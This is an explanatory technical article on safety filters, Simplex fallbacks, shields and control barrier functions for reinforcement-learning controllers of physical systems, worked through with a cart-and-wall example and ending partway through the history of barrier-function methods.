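# Building safety monitoring and intervention into the actions of reinforcement learning policies for continuous control

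## How a learning controller, a safety monitor and a fallback work together

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to more reward. In continuous control, the actions are quantities on a scale, such as the force on a cart, the thrust of a drone's rotors or the dose from an insulin pump. Trial and error is a problem for such systems because some errors can't be undone. Engineers therefore often pair the learned controller with a safety filter, which checks each action before the machine carries it out and changes the action if it would lead to harm. The filter is usually a separate component between the controller and the machine. Some recent designs build the check into the controller itself, so that it also shapes what the controller learns.

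### How the policy learns

The state is the list of numbers that describes the system at one moment, such as the position and speed of a cart on a track. A policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that turns a state into an action. At each time step the policy outputs an action, the system moves to a new state, and a reward function written by the designer assigns a number to the step. Training aims to maximise the expected return. The return is the sum of the rewards over time, with the reward at each later step discounted by another factor of γ, a number slightly below 1.

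Policies for continuous control usually output a Gaussian distribution over actions, with a mean μ(s), which is the network's current best guess in state s, and a standard deviation σ(s). The controller then draws the action a = μ(s) + σ(s)·ε, where ε is random noise. A policy with a mean of 0.3 m/s² and a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s² will mostly output accelerations between −0.1 and 0.7 m/s². This exploration noise lets the learner discover better actions, so it has to stay on during training, but it can be removed afterwards. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, evaluated their trained policies by executing the mean alone.

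The algorithm in that paper, soft actor-critic (SAC), trains a policy (the actor) alongside a critic, a second network Q(s, a) that estimates the return to be had from taking action a in state s. SAC stores every step it has taken in a replay pool, as a record of state, action, reward and next state. It trains the critic on batches from the pool, moving Q(s, a) towards the reward received plus γ times the estimated value of the next state. Because the critic is a differentiable function of the action, the algorithm can compute how the estimate would change if the action were slightly larger or smaller, and it passes that information back to the actor. Leaving out some terms particular to SAC, the update direction for the policy's parameters θ is

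∇θ J = E[ ∇θ π(s) · ∇a Q(s, a) ]

The first factor is how the action changes with the parameters, and the second is how the critic's estimate changes with the action. If an acceleration slightly above 0.3 m/s² would raise the estimate, the update raises the mean acceleration in that state. SAC also adds a bonus for randomness so that the noise does not die out too early. It trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates, since critics tend to overestimate. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) still list SAC among modern RL algorithms in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, along with proximal policy optimization (PPO) and DreamerV3.

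Exploration on real hardware can damage the hardware. Haarnoja and colleagues taught a small four-legged robot, the Minitaur, to walk in about two hours of real-world training, or roughly 400 episodes. A person had to reset the robot when it fell, and they note that too many falls would eventually damage it. A small robot can withstand a fair number of falls, but the same procedure would be unacceptable for a car.

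### Hard constraints and cost budgets

Researchers mean at least two different things when they call a policy safe. Much of the safe RL literature works with a budget. Each step carries a cost c(s, a), high when something undesirable happens, and the policy must keep the expected total below a limit B:

E[ Σ c(s, a) ] ≤ B

A hard constraint instead requires that the system never enter a specified set of failure states. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this as a requirement that the state stay outside the failure set at every time step with probability 1.

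The difference is large at common cost limits. Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated test tasks, has a native cost limit of 25, according to *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Suppose each unsafe step costs 1 and an episode lasts 1,000 steps. A policy that has no unsafe steps in 49 out of 50 episodes but spends the entire fiftieth inside a hazard has an average cost of 20 per episode, which is within the limit.

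A small enough budget for the expected number of unsafe steps also limits the probability that any unsafe step occurs. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven ways of writing a safety constraint, using the fact that the probability of at least one unsafe step can never exceed the expected number of unsafe steps. A budget of 0.01 unsafe steps per episode therefore caps the chance of failure at 1%, while a budget of 25 puts no cap on it. Oh and colleagues describe their hard constraint as the limiting case in which the budget is zero.

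Safety during training matters as much as the safety of the final policy. Mestres and colleagues write that the established budget methods generally do not guarantee that the constraint holds throughout learning. Their own method bounds the constraint violation at every update with high probability, up to an error that depends on the bias of the estimates and the number of trial runs. It can handle a limit on the probability of collision as well as a limit on average cost, but the bound still applies to an average or a probability over many runs. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise states that its theorem covers the expected cost of every policy the learner executes and does not guarantee that each run stays under the limit. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead turns the budget into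 a check on single actions, by deriving a cost threshold for the next action from the remaining budget and time.

Which kind of guarantee is appropriate depends on the stakes. In *The Safety Filter*, a review of this family of methods, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) consider a probabilistic guarantee reasonable for a robot vacuum cleaner but much less so for a self-driving car, where dangerous events are rare and statistics easily miss them. They also explain that hard guarantees are conditional, in answer to the complaint that such guarantees promise an impossible "absolute safety". A hard guarantee rules out a specified class of failure only while the system operates within stated conditions.

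### The cart, the wall and the recoverable set

A hard constraint cannot be enforced by checking whether the system has failed yet. Consider a cart that moves at speed v towards a wall at distance d, with a motor that can change its speed by at most 1 m/s² in either direction. At full braking the cart needs v seconds to stop. Its average speed over that time is v/2, so it covers v²/2 metres. The cart can avoid the wall exactly when

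v²/2 ≤ d

At v = 1 m/s and d = 0.4 m, the cart has not hit anything yet, but a crash is certain because it needs 0.5 m to stop and has only 0.4 m. With the brakes fully on, it reaches the wall about 0.55 seconds later at 0.45 m/s.

Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, uses the same braking problem to distinguish two sets of states. The constraint set contains every state in which the cart is not in collision. The recoverable set contains only those from which some sequence of permitted actions avoids collision forever. It is strictly smaller, and the remaining states in the constraint set are "inevitable collision states". A set is controlled-invariant if, from every state in it, some permitted action keeps the system in the set. The recoverable set is the largest controlled-invariant set within the constraint set.

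The inequality also gives a safety margin for the cart, d − v²/2, the distance that would remain after an emergency stop. While the cart rolls towards the wall with acceleration a, the margin changes at the rate −v(1 + a). Full braking (a = −1) keeps the margin constant, and every other action reduces it. The margin cannot increase until the cart has stopped and begun to reverse.

The margin is reliable only if the model used to calculate it is accurate. If the wheels are wet and the cart can brake at only 0.8 m/s², a stop from 1 m/s takes 0.625 m. A monitor that still assumes braking at 1 m/s² would let the cart continue at 0.55 m from the wall, where it can no longer stop in time.

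The cart's recoverable set can be derived with school physics, but for most machines nobody can write the set down. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit of exact numerical methods at about six continuous state variables, because the computation grows exponentially with the number of variables. A drone in free flight has twelve. Designers therefore often use a smaller set that they can certify, and the filter then intervenes earlier than necessary. *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (2026) shows this effect on essentially the same cart, with a task controller that always accelerates at +1 and a backup that always brakes at −1. A filter built on a small certified set began to alter the task controller's commands shortly after the start of the run, while one built on a larger set left them unchanged for longer.

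### Monitor, fallback and intervention rule

Hsu and colleagues argue that safety filters with very different origins share three parts. The safety monitor scores how close the present state, or a proposed action, is to danger. It may use a formula or a stored function, such as d − v²/2, or simulate the proposed action followed by the fallback. The fallback policy is a controller meant to keep the system safe when started from any recoverable state. For the cart, it is the brake. The intervention rule determines when, and how far, the executed action departs from the proposed one.

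A general theorem guarantees that the system never fails, whatever the learned policy proposes, if three conditions hold. First, the monitor must be sound: it passes an action only if the system has not failed and the fallback could still keep it safe after that action, under any disturbance the model allows. A sound monitor may still reject harmless actions. Second, the intervention rule must ensure that whenever the fallback's own action would pass the check, the executed action passes too. A filter can do this without ever running the fallback. Third, the system must start in a state where the fallback's action passes. Each executed action then leads to a state from which the fallback still works, so the fallback is always available.

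Suppose the cart is 0.7 m from the wall and moving toward it at 1 m/s, which leaves a margin of 0.2 m beyond the distance it needs to stop. The controller chooses a new action every 0.1 s, and the policy proposes full acceleration. One step later the cart would be 0.595 m from the wall and need 0.605 m to stop, so the monitor rejects the action. The highest acceleration that keeps the cart recoverable is about 0.91 m/s². Exploration noise alone can push the action above this limit. A policy with a mean of 0.5 m/s² and a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s² would exceed it about one time in twelve.

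There are three common ways to intervene:

- Replacement discards the proposed action and runs the fallback instead, so the cart brakes at −1.
- Projection moves the proposed action to the nearest action judged safe, so the cart accelerates at 0.91.
- Blending executes a weighted average of the proposed action and a safe action, (1 − λ)·proposed + λ·safe, so with an intervention weight λ of 0.5 the cart coasts at 0.

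The projected action interferes least with the task at this step, but it leaves the cart with almost no margin, and a tenth of a second later only full braking is safe. Replacement has a similar problem if the policy keeps pushing towards the wall, because control then switches back and forth between the policy and the fallback. Hsu and colleagues warn of such chatter and erratic motion near the edge of the safe set. Control barrier functions make the approach to the edge more gradual by limiting how fast the margin may shrink.

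The choice of rule also affects learning. With a filter in place, the critic may score the executed action rather than the one the policy proposed, so the critic's gradient has to pass through the intervention rule to reach the policy. Under replacement, the executed action does not depend on the proposal. The critic's gradient with respect to the proposal is therefore zero, and the actor gets no information from it about how to avoid the next intervention. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, make this a main argument for blending inside the policy, in a design they call AutoSafe. They add that researchers have worked mostly on monitors and fallbacks and comparatively little on the rule that connects them.

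Oh and colleagues treat the filter as a black box within the environment, so the critic learns the value of proposing an action, whether or not the filter changes it. They prove that a filter does not reduce final performance if it intervenes only when the proposed action would take the system out of the recoverable set. The older Simplex architecture also keeps the safety mechanism outside the untrusted controller, switching to a separate trusted controller when the safety margin runs low. Researchers disagree about where the safety check should sit in the process of producing an action and how abruptly it should intervene.

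## The case for overriding unsafe actions from outside the policy

Many engineers keep the safety check outside the policy because they cannot verify the policy. A neural network with thousands of parameters is usually too complex to prove correct, but a brake and a rule for when to apply it may be simple enough. Lui Sha, a computer scientist who helped develop the Simplex architecture, calls this principle "using simplicity to control complexity".

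Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting program. Suppose a programmer has verified a slow sorting routine but cannot verify a much faster one. The fast routine can still run inside a small verified wrapper, which lets it reorder the items but not change them, and then checks that the result is in order. If the fast routine is late or wrong, the slow one sorts the items instead, so the output is correct whatever the fast routine does.

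There is no such simple test for whether a steering command is correct, so Sha's solution is to check the state that the command would lead to. If the simple controller could still recover from that state, the system carries out the complex controller's command. The Boeing 777 works on this principle. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, and its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can stabilise.

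The separation also makes the complex part easier to change. *S3A* (2012), which adapts Simplex to protect against malware, notes that designers can safely upgrade the complex controller under this architecture. That matters for RL, where the controller changes with every update. Oh and colleagues add that a designer needs to compute a filter only once for any number of tasks, as long as the system's dynamics and failure states stay the same. A drone could use one filter for both inspection and delivery, but a heavy parcel would change its dynamics and might require a new filter.

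Engineers disagree about how much of the outside system they have to verify in advance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one school that requires extensive verification of the fallback, the monitor and the switching logic, and another that assumes nothing about the fallback's safety. In the second approach, the system has to check at run time that the fallback's next moves would be safe. The fallback can be very simple in either case. In Auto GCAS, a system that stops aircraft from flying into the ground, the fallback is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

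### Simplex: a linear fallback inside an ellipsoid

In a 1999 case study of an inverted pendulum, Danbing Seto and Lui Sha published a procedure for designing the fallback and the monitor together. Sha presented the general architecture in a 2001 article. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes the architecture as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. Cao and colleagues set out the steps of the 1999 procedure and use it to build the fallback for their experiments.

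The designer first replaces the real dynamics with a linear model, in which the next state is As + Ba. The state s is measured from a safe operating point, such as a pendulum standing upright, so s = 0 means that the system is exactly there. The fallback is also linear:

a = Fs

The matrix F determines how strongly the fallback reacts to each kind of deviation. The monitor uses an ellipsoid around the operating point, described by a second matrix P:

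sᵀPs ≤ 1

The quantity sᵀPs is zero at the operating point and grows with distance from it. The safety margin is 1 − sᵀPs, which falls to zero at the surface of the ellipsoid.

The designer wants the largest ellipsoid that the fallback can defend. F and P are both unknown, and they appear multiplied together in the conditions, which makes a direct search difficult. The procedure therefore works with Q = P⁻¹ and R = FQ. With these variables the problem becomes a semidefinite program, a kind of convex optimisation problem that standard software can solve. The program maximises log det Q, which increases with the volume of the ellipsoid, under these conditions:

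- Every safety limit, written as dᵀs ≤ 1, must satisfy dᵀQd ≤ 1. This keeps the whole ellipsoid on the permitted side of the limit.
- The fallback must satisfy (A + BF)ᵀP(A + BF) ⪯ αP for some α below 1. Each step under the fallback then reduces sᵀPs to at most α times its previous value, so the state cannot leave the ellipsoid.
- The fallback must satisfy FQFᵀ ⪯ (1/β)I. This limits the size of its actions to 1/√β anywhere in the ellipsoid, so that it never asks the motor for more than the motor can deliver.

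The solution gives P = Q⁻¹ and F = RQ⁻¹.

A cart on a track with walls 1 m to either side of the centre is simple enough to check by hand. The cart's position relative to the centre is x, its velocity is v, and its acceleration is limited to 1 m/s² as before. The fallback a = −0.5x − v steers the cart back to the centre. Under this fallback, x² + 2v² changes at the rate −4v², so it never grows. A cart that starts inside the ellipse x² + 2v² ≤ 1 therefore never reaches a wall, and the fallback never needs an acceleration above 0.87 m/s². This ellipse is valid, although it isn't the largest possible.

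Suppose the policy chooses an action every 0.1 s and the fallback takes over when the margin 1 − x² − 2v² falls to 0.3. At x = 0.6 m and v = 0.4 m/s the margin is 0.32, so the policy stays in control. If the policy lets the cart coast, one step later the cart is at 0.64 m and the margin is 0.27, so the fallback takes over and brakes at 0.72 m/s².

The threshold is above zero because the policy can reduce the margin between checks. In this example, the worst action from a margin of 0.3 leaves a margin of about 0.02 after 0.1 s, so the cart is still inside the ellipse when the fallback takes over. A threshold of 0.2 would be too low.

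The ellipse is also quite conservative. When the fallback took over, the cart was 0.36 m from the wall and needed only 0.08 m to stop. At the centre of the track, the ellipse allows 0.71 m/s, although a cart moving at 1.41 m/s could still stop before the wall by braking fully. The designer gives up half the available speed so that the monitor can be a single formula.

### Simplex around a deep network

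In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built Simplex systems around neural networks on two real machines. The first was a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor swings a horizontal arm to balance a rod hinged at its end. A small network with 769 parameters, trained in simulation, balanced the rod. The fallback was a linear controller, and the monitor checked whether the angles and angular speeds of the arm and the rod stayed inside an ellipsoid.

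Sha's 2008 paper requires that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple component, and that the simple component always runs on time. Nesti and colleagues met the first requirement with a hypervisor, a layer of software that divides one computer into isolated virtual machines. The network ran under Linux in one virtual machine, with no direct access to the motor or its sensors, while the monitor and the fallback ran in the other under a real-time operating system. To meet the second requirement, they ran the monitor every 2 ms and had it check that the network had delivered a fresh output. The slowest round trip through the network took 3.98 ms of the 4 ms available.

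The fallback took over when sᵀPs reached 1, and the network regained control only when sᵀPs fell below 0.1. Nesti and colleagues chose this gap to prevent frequent switching. In a demonstration, a strong push sent the pendulum towards instability. The fallback brought it back near the upright position, and the network then resumed control.

Nesti and colleagues acknowledge a gap in their monitor. It checked the present state, whereas Sha's rule concerns the state that would follow the command, so a single bad command could in principle carry the pendulum past the point of recovery before the next check. They left out the prediction step because time and computing resources were short and their ellipsoid was a cautious estimate. The problem never occurred in their experiments. They also tested states on the surface of the ellipsoid in simulation, varying the model's parameters by 5%, and the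 fallback did not fail from any of them. Those tests are good evidence for one pendulum, but they don't prove that the fallback will always work.

Their second machine was a wheeled rover that an RL-trained network drove down a corridor. They had no convenient equations for everything that could go wrong, so they replaced the ellipsoid with three zones based on distances from a laser scanner. The two outer zones capped the speed at 1.5 and 1 m/s. The inner zone triggered a stop, and a person had to acknowledge it before the network could drive again. A cardboard box thrown in front of the rover triggered the stop within one 100 ms scan. In a simulated attack that doubled the network's speed commands, the zones limited the rover's speed and it still completed the course.

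Nesti and colleagues made the side zones smaller than the front ones because larger zones would have caused many false stops in a corridor only about two metres wide. The smaller zones were adequate because the network's normal output could not exceed 1 m/s. The safety case for the sides therefore depends partly on a property of the network, a dependence the architecture was supposed to avoid.

### Shielding

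Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, reached a similar design from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs. They start with a rule written in temporal logic, a language for statements about sequences of events. The rule can be as simple as "the water level never falls below 1 litre". It can also depend on past events, as in "whenever a valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds". A set of forbidden physical states can't express this second rule unless the state also includes a timer.

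The designer translates the rule into a finite automaton, which tracks whether the system has obeyed the rule so far, and combines it with a coarse finite model of the environment. The model must be conservative, meaning that it allows everything the real environment could do. An algorithm then treats the combination as a game in which the controller must prevent violations whatever the environment does.

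A standard algorithm for solving such a game starts with every state that obeys the rule. It repeatedly removes any state where the environment can make a move after which every controller action leaves the remaining set, and it stops when there are no more states to remove. The remaining states form the winning region, the finite counterpart of the recoverable set.

A preemptive shield gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, while a post-posed shield checks the learner's chosen action and changes it only if it is unsafe. Alshiekh and colleagues emphasise that the safety guarantee holds both during and after training, however slowly the learner improves. Like Sha, they argue for keeping safety clearly separate from performance.

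Continuous control makes both versions harder. A drone's safe thrusts can't be listed one by one, and dividing each of its twelve state variables into only ten intervals would produce 10¹² cells. Alshiekh and colleagues argue that the amount of computation depends on the rule and the abstract model, so a designer can leave out variables that don't affect safety, but most of the variables probably do affect safety when a drone is near an obstacle. Oh and colleagues therefore distinguish shields from safety filters, which work directly on the original continuous states.

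### Stored values and simulated rollouts

A value-based monitor is one of the two main ways a filter for a continuous system can judge an action. It evaluates a function prepared in advance, such as 1 − sᵀPs or a neural network trained to estimate the safety margin. This is fast, and the pendulum's margin took less than half a microsecond to compute. Obtaining an accurate function is harder, and an error in it may go unnoticed until the machine enters the region where the function is wrong.

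A rollout-based monitor instead simulates the proposed action for one step, followed by the fallback, and passes the action only if the simulation ends in a state known to be safe. This works without a formula for the recoverable set. For the earlier cart, which was 0.7 m from a wall and moving at 1 m/s, the monitor simulates full acceleration for 0.1 s and then full braking. The simulated cart hits the wall, so the monitor rejects the action.

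Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023), in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a shield of this kind for robots. At every time step, the shield attaches a complete failsafe manoeuvre, usually a stop, to one step of the intended movement. It then computes all the space the robot could occupy, given errors in the model and the measurements, and all the space nearby obstacles could reach. The robot carries out the step if the two never overlap; otherwise it follows the last failsafe manoeuvre that passed the check. Because the robot starts at rest in a safe state and always has a verified manoeuvre in reserve, the safety guarantee holds indefinitely by induction.

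The drawback of a rollout is that the computer has to simulate many steps before every action. The rollout's accuracy depends on the simulator, and how many actions the monitor allows depends on the fallback. A fallback that brakes at half strength needs twice the distance to stop, so the monitor would reject actions that a better fallback could make safe. The monitor would be unnecessarily cautious but still sound, as long as the simulation covers what can really happen.

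Oh and colleagues built a value-based monitor and a rollout-based monitor around the same learned fallback for a simulated car. They describe the value-based monitor as an approximation without formal guarantees. The rollout-based one is valid because a stopped car is known to be safe in those tasks. A rollout can therefore turn an unproven fallback into a reliable filter, which is the main reason to accept the computation it requires.

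### Why a perfect filter does not lower the final return

Several earlier papers cited by Oh and colleagues report that filtering limits how good a policy can become at its task. The theorem that Oh and colleagues published in the IASEAI conference proceedings in July 2026 gives conditions under which a filter does not limit the policy's performance in the long run.

The theorem compares two problems. The first, a safety-critical decision process, adds the hard constraint to the usual objective, with F as the failure set:

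maximise E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]  subject to  Pr( sₜ ∉ F for all t ) = 1

Let Ω* be the largest recoverable set. For each state s in Ω*, let A_safe(s) be the set of actions certain to keep the next state in Ω*. A policy satisfies the constraint from every state in Ω* exactly when it chooses only actions in A_safe(s) at each such state s.

The second problem is a filtered decision process, which has no constraint. The filter φ is part of the environment. When the policy proposes a, the environment responds as if the policy had chosen φ(s, a), and pays the reward for that action. Oh and colleagues call the filter perfect if it meets two conditions:

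- φ(s, a) is always in A_safe(s), whatever the policy proposes.
- φ(s, a) = a whenever a is already in A_safe(s).

The theorem has three parts, all of which assume a perfect filter. The system stays in Ω* throughout training, whichever learning algorithm is used. An algorithm that converges on ordinary decision processes also converges on the filtered one. A policy that comes within ε of the best return in the filtered process also comes within ε of the best safe return in the original problem, provided the same filter stays in place.

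The safety claim follows by induction, since training starts in Ω* and every executed action keeps the system there. Convergence follows because the filter is effectively part of the learning algorithm's environment, and the filtered process is an ordinary decision process with fixed dynamics and bounded rewards.

The optimality claim rests on the Bellman equation, which defines the best achievable value of a state as the best immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. In the filtered process the policy can propose anything, but the only actions that ever reach the machine are those in A_safe(s), and it can obtain each of them by proposing it. For any estimate V of the value of the next state s′, therefore,

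sup over all a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[V(s′)] } = sup over a in A_safe(s) of { r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] }

On the left, s′ is the state that follows the filtered action. The right-hand side is the Bellman equation for the safety-critical problem. Because γ is below 1, the equation has only one solution, so the best achievable value is the same in both problems. A learned policy and its filter also produce the same movements in both problems, so they fall short of the best value by the same amount in each.

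The proof does not depend on which safe action the filter substitutes. When the cart is 0.7 m from the wall, the safe accelerations range from −1 to about 0.91 m/s². A filter that substitutes full braking for every unsafe proposal has the same optimum as one that substitutes 0.91 m/s². The theorem therefore covers both projection and replacement, and gives no reason to prefer either.

### What the theorem assumes

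Perfect filters are rare because designers usually have to replace Ω* with a smaller certified set or a learned approximation. If the filter is sound but uses a smaller recoverable set, the same proof applies to that set, so the learner can still reach the best return available to a policy that never leaves it. In the cart example, restricting the cart to the ellipse would not reduce the return if the task were to hold the cart near the centre of the track, but would reduce it a lot if the task were to cross the track quickly, since the ellipse halves the permitted speed at the centre. If an approximation lets some unsafe actions through, the filter no longer guarantees safety.

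Training must also start inside Ω*. Oh and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable, because no stationary policy (one whose choice depends only on the current state) can guarantee safety from outside Ω*. The requirement is easy to meet in a simulator, which can place the machine anywhere. On hardware, someone has to make sure that every episode starts inside Ω*. The dynamics must also stay fixed.

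The convergence claim holds only if the learning algorithm itself is guaranteed to converge. Oh and colleagues give examples such as Q-learning with a table of values, and they note that conditions such as sufficient exploration must still hold with the filter in place. Such proofs generally don't cover deep networks, so for SAC with large networks, the theorem shows that the filter leaves a good solution available, but not that training will find it.

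The result is also asymptotic. Oh and colleagues leave the speed of learning to future work, though the filter did not slow learning in their experiments. The cart example suggests how it could. Suppose the best acceleration is 0.91 m/s², at the edge of the safe range, and the filter replaces unsafe proposals with full braking at −1 m/s². A policy that aims for 0.91 with some exploration noise will overshoot and trigger braking about half the time. This lowers its average return even though its aim is optimal, so it will probably learn to aim lower while the noise is on. The optimum is unchanged, as the theorem guarantees, but a noisy learner may approach it slowly.

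### Abrupt overrides and an earlier check

Critics of outside filters object to how the machine behaves when the filter intervenes. Thumm and colleagues mention sudden braking and high torques, which can be uncomfortable for people nearby and hard on the robot. A full stop also loses time, because the robot has to get moving again. Oh and colleagues discuss earlier studies that found chattering in policies that did not account for the filter. Cao and colleagues add that a sudden switch makes the system's response discontinuous near the boundary, which they expect to make the policy's updates noisier and bias the critic.

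The theorem partly addresses this. A policy trained with the filter in place learns from the consequences of each override, so if chattering lowers its return, the optimal policy avoids chattering. This does not help if the filter is added only after training. It also does not help if the reward does not account for jerky motion, because the optimal policy may then brake hard repeatedly.

Nesti and colleagues' separate threshold for returning control reduces chattering, but it can interfere with the task. Suppose the cart must park 0.8 m from the centre and the filter uses their thresholds. The cart can rest there safely, but if it arrives at more than about 0.42 m/s, it leaves the ellipse, and the fallback drives it back to within 0.32 m of the centre before returning control to the policy.

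Another option is to subtract a penalty from the reward at each intervention. Thumm and colleagues tried this on a simulated navigation task and found the method very sensitive to the size of the penalty. A penalty of 0.01 had no effect on the number of interventions. With a penalty of 0.1, the agent learned to avoid the shield above all else, and its performance on the task collapsed.

Thumm and colleagues propose intervening before the failsafe has to. Their method relies on each policy action lasting several time steps while the shield checks every step. Suppose the cart is 1 m from the wall and moving towards it at 0.8 m/s, and the policy proposes full acceleration for the next 0.5 s. A shield that checks one step ahead allows the acceleration for the first three 0.1 s steps and then has to brake fully.

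Their first method, proactive replacement, prevents this by checking the whole action in advance:

1. The method simulates all 0.5 s of the proposed action, followed by the failsafe stop. Here the cart would hit the wall, so the action fails the check.
2. It then draws replacement actions at random from the full range of possible actions and checks each one in the same way. For the cart, any acceleration up to about 0.48 m/s² passes, so roughly three draws in four succeed.
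3. The robot executes the first replacement that passes. If none passes within a fixed number of tries, it executes a neutral action, such as zero acceleration.

The ordinary shield still runs beneath the new check, so safety never depends on that check. Thumm and colleagues report that their policies performed well, with no safety violations and few failsafe interventions. They also demonstrated the approach on a six-joint robot arm working near people.

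Proactive replacement makes the failsafe trigger less often, but the replacement action is unrelated to the one the policy chose. The cart's policy chose full acceleration, and a random draw could as easily give −0.6 as 0.4. Thumm and colleagues also tested proactive projection, which searches for a safe action close to the policy's choice.

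## The case for correcting actions inside the policy by projection

Proactive projection stays closer to the policy's choice than a random replacement does, but the learner still has to learn its effect by trial and error. If the filter changes an acceleration of 1 m/s² to −0.5 m/s², the learner receives only the resulting state and reward. The designer can instead make the projection the last layer of the policy network. The correction has a known formula, so the training algorithm can differentiate it to calculate how a small change in the network's output would change the executed action.

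*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compares making the projection part of the environment, which it calls "safe environment RL", with making it part of the policy, which it calls "safe policy RL". The critic scores the proposed action in safe environment RL and the executed action in safe policy RL, where the gradient reaches the policy through the projection. Safe policy RL therefore requires a description of the safe actions from which a computer can calculate the projection and its derivatives. Many designs use a control barrier function to supply this description.

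### The control barrier condition

A control barrier function is a safety margin h(s) together with a limit on how fast the controller may let it shrink. The method usually assumes that the action enters the dynamics linearly:

ds/dt = f(s) + g(s)a

Here f(s) is how the system would move with a zero action, and g(s) is how strongly the action affects each part of the state. The margin changes at the rate ∇h(s)·(f(s) + g(s)a), and the control barrier condition is

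∇h(s)·(f(s) + g(s)a) + αh(s) ≥ 0

The designer chooses the positive constant α. The condition lets the margin shrink quickly far from danger but not at all at the boundary, where h = 0. If the condition holds at every moment, h never falls below h(0)e^(−αt), so it never becomes negative. A function h is a control barrier function only if, in every state of the safe set, some action within the actuator's limits satisfies the condition. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, consider finding such a function the main difficulty, since using one is straightforward.

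For the cart at distance d from a wall, the margin h = d − v²/2 changes at the rate −v(1 + a). While the cart is moving towards the wall, the condition therefore becomes

a ≤ αh/v − 1

At v = 1 m/s and d = 1 m, the margin is 0.5 m. With α = 1, the highest permitted acceleration is −0.5 m/s², so the projection changes a proposed +1 m/s² to −0.5 m/s². With α = 4, the limit is +1 m/s² and the projection leaves the proposed action unchanged. Full braking satisfies the condition whenever h is at least zero, so this h is a valid control barrier function for this motor.

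A filter that only checked whether the cart could still stop after the next 0.1 s would have allowed full acceleration here. The barrier condition intervenes much earlier, but more gently. If the policy keeps outputting +1 and α is 1, the cart brakes at 0.5 to about 0.6 m/s² for the first second, then moves towards the wall ever more slowly without ever needing to brake fully.

The guarantee applies when the controller corrects the action continuously. If it holds the action at −0.5 for 0.1 s, the margin ends at 0.451 m, slightly below the guaranteed 0.452 m. Yun and colleagues therefore assume a sufficiently fast control rate when they extend their guarantee to the motion between two decisions.

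### Relative degree

The distance d does not work as the margin in the barrier condition. Its derivative is −v whatever the motor does, so the inequality contains no action to correct. The acceleration appears only in the second derivative of d. A margin's relative degree is the number of differentiations needed before the action appears. It is two for d, and one for d − v²/2 while the cart is moving.

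A common remedy is a high-order barrier function. The designer defines a new margin ψ = dh/dt + kh, with a positive constant k, and applies the barrier condition to ψ. For h = d and k = α = 1, the new margin is d − v and the condition becomes a ≤ d − 2v. The condition now includes the action, but the motor may be too weak to satisfy it. At v = 1.5 m/s and d = 1.5 m, the condition requires braking at 1.5 m/s². The motor's limit is 1 m/s², although the cart could stop within 1.125 m at that limit.

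Yun and colleagues found another limitation with a simulated quadrotor flying under a ceiling. When altitude is differentiated repeatedly, thrust appears before the tilt commands do. The high-order condition therefore contained only thrust, so the filter could not tilt the vehicle to avoid the ceiling.

### The nearest safe action

In any given state, the barrier condition is a linear inequality in the action, n·a + b ≥ 0. The vector n is g(s)ᵀ∇h(s), and the number b is ∇h(s)·f(s) + αh(s). The inequality divides the action space into a permitted half and a forbidden half. Projection finds the permitted action a′ nearest to the proposal a:

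minimise ‖a′ − a‖²  subject to  n·a′ + b ≥ 0

The designer can add actuator limits and further barriers as extra linear constraints. The problem is then a quadratic program, which has a quadratic objective and linear constraints, and standard software solves it quickly. With one constraint, no solver is necessary, because the solution has a closed form:

φ(s, a) = a + n · max(0, −(n·a + b)) / ‖n‖²

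If the proposal satisfies the inequality, the maximum is zero and the action stays as it is. Otherwise the formula moves the action along n just far enough to reach the boundary. For the cart at v = 1 and d = 1, n is −1 and b is −0.5. The proposal a = 1 gives n·a + b = −1.5, so the correction is −1.5 and the executed action is −0.5.

### From safety layers to barrier functions

Gal Dalal and colleagues used this closed form in 2018. Their safety layer used a linear model learned from data to predict how each action would change the safety measurements, and it assumed that at most one constraint mattered at a time. That year Tu-Hoa Pham and colleagues published OptLayer, which made a constrained optimisation problem the last layer of the network. Markgraf and colleagues describe OptLayer's training as two updates, one for the proposed action with a penalty and one for the corrected action.

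Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions*, combined RL with control barrier functions in an algorithm called RL-CBF. It uses a barrier condition for discrete time steps:

h(next state) ≥ (1 − η)·h(present state)

The constant η lies between 0 and 1. A value of 0.1 lets the margin shrink by at most a tenth per step.

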